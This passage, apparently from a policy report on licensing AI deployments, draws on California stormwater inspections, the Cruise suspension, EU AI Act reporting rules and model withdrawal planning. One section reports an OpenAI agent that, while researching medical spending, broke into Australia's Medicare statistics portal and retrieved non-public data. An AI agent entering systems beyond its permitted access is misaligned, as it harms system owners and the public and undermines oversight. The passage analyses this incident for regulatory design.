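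Many of the Californian breaches involved documents. Only 74% of sites could produce the required pollution prevention plan, and fewer than half of those plans were complete. Some consultants had sold their clients standard text that didn't fit the site, such as a promise to sweep a bare-earth yard daily. Inspectors also had little to enforce at a site with no plan, because the permit seemed to have no separate rule against poor pollution controls. An AI class licence should therefore put its important limits in the licence itself. If it only requires each firm to write a safety plan and follow it, a firm with no plan may break fewer rules than a firm that falls short of an ambitious one.

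The inspectors also doubted some self-reports. Sites could skip sampling if no suitable storm had occurred during working hours, and several inspectors thought firms used this excuse to avoid laboratory bills. A deployer could similarly avoid testing by claiming that its assistant had too few users.

Firms that never registered were another problem. Inspectors in the City of Industry, near Los Angeles, checked local businesses against the list of permit holders and visited those missing from it, along with others that looked relevant. They concluded that 28% of the businesses they evaluated should have registered but had not. Naeser and colleagues extrapolate this to about 28,000 sites across California, three times the number on the register. One heavily industrial city is a weak basis for that figure, but any sample drawn from a register will miss unregistered firms.

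Second visits helped a lot. Inspectors returned to 101 sites that had done badly, after the regulator had written to each one and given it 45 days to comply. The number with a plan rose from 56 to 96, and the number carrying out the controls in their plan rose from 19 to 76, so most of these firms could evidently comply once asked. Tetra Tech was assessing its own work, and poor performers tend to improve somewhat anyway, but the change is too large for these factors to explain much of it.

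Naeser and colleagues recommend a visit every two or three years. Visiting 20,000 AI deployments every three years, at eight hours a visit, would take about 33 reviewers. The regulator also needs staff to act on the findings. California cut its inspections from 763 to 292 in the second year, partly because the regional water boards lacked the staff to process the reports.

### The Medicare portal

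Reporting can also fail when a well-resourced company holds the evidence. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test, so no class licence would have covered it, but the reporting delays are relevant to any reporting rule. ACS's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the dates, drawing on documents released to the Australian parliament.

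| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing billions of past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency notices the email | 84 |
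| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. It attributed the gap between August and September to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Checking is reasonable, but the company could have sent a two-line warning first and the details later.

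A deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident would have shortened only the 29 days after 12 August. The other 54 days passed before OpenAI knew about the incident. To shorten that earlier period, a licence would have to require hosts to search their logs at set intervals, perhaps daily for agents that can reach outside systems.

The government was slow too. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for public tips, and nobody opened the message for almost 36 hours. A regulator that requires reports within days needs staff to check its reporting inbox at weekends.

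A legal duty to report doesn't guarantee prompt reporting. Federal auditors found that Services Australia had reported 117 of 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator 50 or more days after learning of them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*.

On 10 November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters that they included mandatory reporting by AI companies (CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*). However, the text quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) only recommends that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* adds that companies that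 report in time can expect some protection from penalties, similar to what the NRC's amnesty offered.

### Reporting duties in the EU

Article 73 of the EU AI Act already sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents involving high-risk systems. The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that the system probably caused it, and normally no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the authorities.

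Even if Australia had had the 15-day rule, it probably would not have covered the Medicare case. Under the rule, a serious incident means death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An agent that reads internal files and leaves has arguably done none of these, even though it has shown that it can break in. If the rule had applied, OpenAI's report would have been due by 27 August, two weeks before it arrived.

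Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, which is a larger gap for class licences because they would mostly cover deployments below that level. A shop whose help desk leaked customers' addresses might have duties under data protection law, but not under Article 73. Because the high-risk rules have been postponed, the article will also have little practical effect before December 2027.

Article 55 separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". It sets no deadline in days and uses the same concept of a serious incident.

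A class licence could require firms to report events that they can recognise without judging how much harm was done, such as an agent entering a system it had no permission to enter, or a safeguard being off while customers used the product. The first report could be due within 72 hours and contain only the model version, what happened and whether it is still happening. If each of 20,000 deployments sent one report a year, officials would get about 80 every working day. Software could group the reports by model version, and officials should look into a sudden cluster on one version the same day.

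### From a warning to a suspended class

Once the regulator finds a breach, the response should reach as far as the cause does:

| Response | Who it affects | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Warning with a deadline | One firm | Honest mistakes and missing paperwork |
| Fine | One firm | A breach that saved money |
| Removal from the class | One firm, which may apply for an individual licence | False statements or repeated breaches |
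| Suspension of a feature | Every deployment that uses it | A flaw in one tool, such as payments |
| Suspension of a model version | Every deployment that runs on it | A flaw in the model or its safeguards |
| Suspension of the class | Everyone | A mistake in the class description |

A suspension is temporary and a revocation is permanent, though a long suspension can also put a firm out of business. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act normally requires an agency to give a licence holder written notice and a chance to comply before suspending or revoking the licence. The exceptions are wilful breaches and cases where public health, interest or safety requires faster action.

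Fines tend to be much lower than the legal maximum. The largest to follow from the Californian inspections was $86,500, out of a possible $4.36 million. When the chance of inspection is only 1.5%, a fine at 2% of the maximum does little to deter violations, so the threat of removal from the class probably matters more to most firms.

On 24 October 2023 California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the driverless testing and deployment permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, with immediate effect and no end date. On 2 October a human driver in San Francisco had hit a pedestrian and thrown her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

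The department gave two main reasons. It considered the cars unsafe for public use, and it accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information by first showing officials a video that stopped before the dragging. Cruise disputed the accusation, but in November 2024 it admitted to filing a false report about the crash with federal regulators and agreed to pay $500,000.

Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver on board, so the state could restrict the company without ending all its testing. An AI regulator could likewise suspend a help desk's permission to issue refunds but let it keep answering questions.

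Cruise held individual permits for its own fleet, which made the suspension simple. Its rival Waymo ran different software and kept operating. Under a class licence, a dozen companies might have run Cruise's software, and the state would have needed the power to suspend them all at once.

The department also depended on Cruise to provide the video. A licence could require deployers and hosts to preserve their logs after an incident and send the regulator a copy the same day, before anyone decides how to present them.

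Within days of the suspension, Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country, and it later recalled 950 cars to change their software. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the cost and the competition. The suspension wasn't the only cause of that decision, but a firm can't easily wait out a ban with no end date. When a regulator imposes a suspension, it should say what evidence it would need to lift it.

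### Withdrawing a model that many services use

Unlike Cruise's passengers, who could take another taxi, the customers of a model used in 10,000 products may have no replacement ready. Businesses found this when Anthropic switched off two models overnight in June 2026. A regulator may hesitate to suspend even a faulty model if it knows that doing so will shut down clinics' booking systems.

Whether a regulator should give notice before suspending a model depends on whether the flaw or a sudden stop would cause more harm. Suppose 2,000 clinics use an assistant to write up consultations, and a newly found flaw causes one serious mistake in every 10,000 clinic-days. Two weeks' notice means 28,000 more clinic-days of use, and so 2.8 expected mistakes. If a sudden stop would cause one serious mistake in every 4,000 clinic-days for two weeks, while staff got used to writing notes by hand again,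 it would lead to seven expected mistakes, so giving notice is better. If the flaw instead caused one mistake in every 1,000 clinic-days, notice would lead to 28 expected mistakes, and the regulator should stop the model at once.

Security flaws need different handling because attackers learn where to look when one is announced. The host should first block the attack or switch off the affected feature, and the regulator can then give notice of the full withdrawal.

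Notice is much more useful if each deployer has already chosen a fallback. The easiest is an earlier version of the same model, since the deployer's instructions will probably still work and the earlier version won't have a fault introduced by an update. It doesn't help if the fault is older or if the developer loses its permission. A model from another company works in those cases, though it may share some of the same errors, and the deployer will have to adapt its instructions and test them. For a few uses, the best fallback is to have a person do the work by telephone.

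Fallbacks can also fail together. If 7,000 of the 10,000 deployers name the same second model, its host may not have enough computers to serve them all when they switch on the same morning. Deployers should therefore register their fallback as well as their main model, so that the regulator can see in advance when too many have named the same one and ask some to choose another. The regulator could also require each deployer to run on its fallback for one day a year, on a date the deployer chooses.
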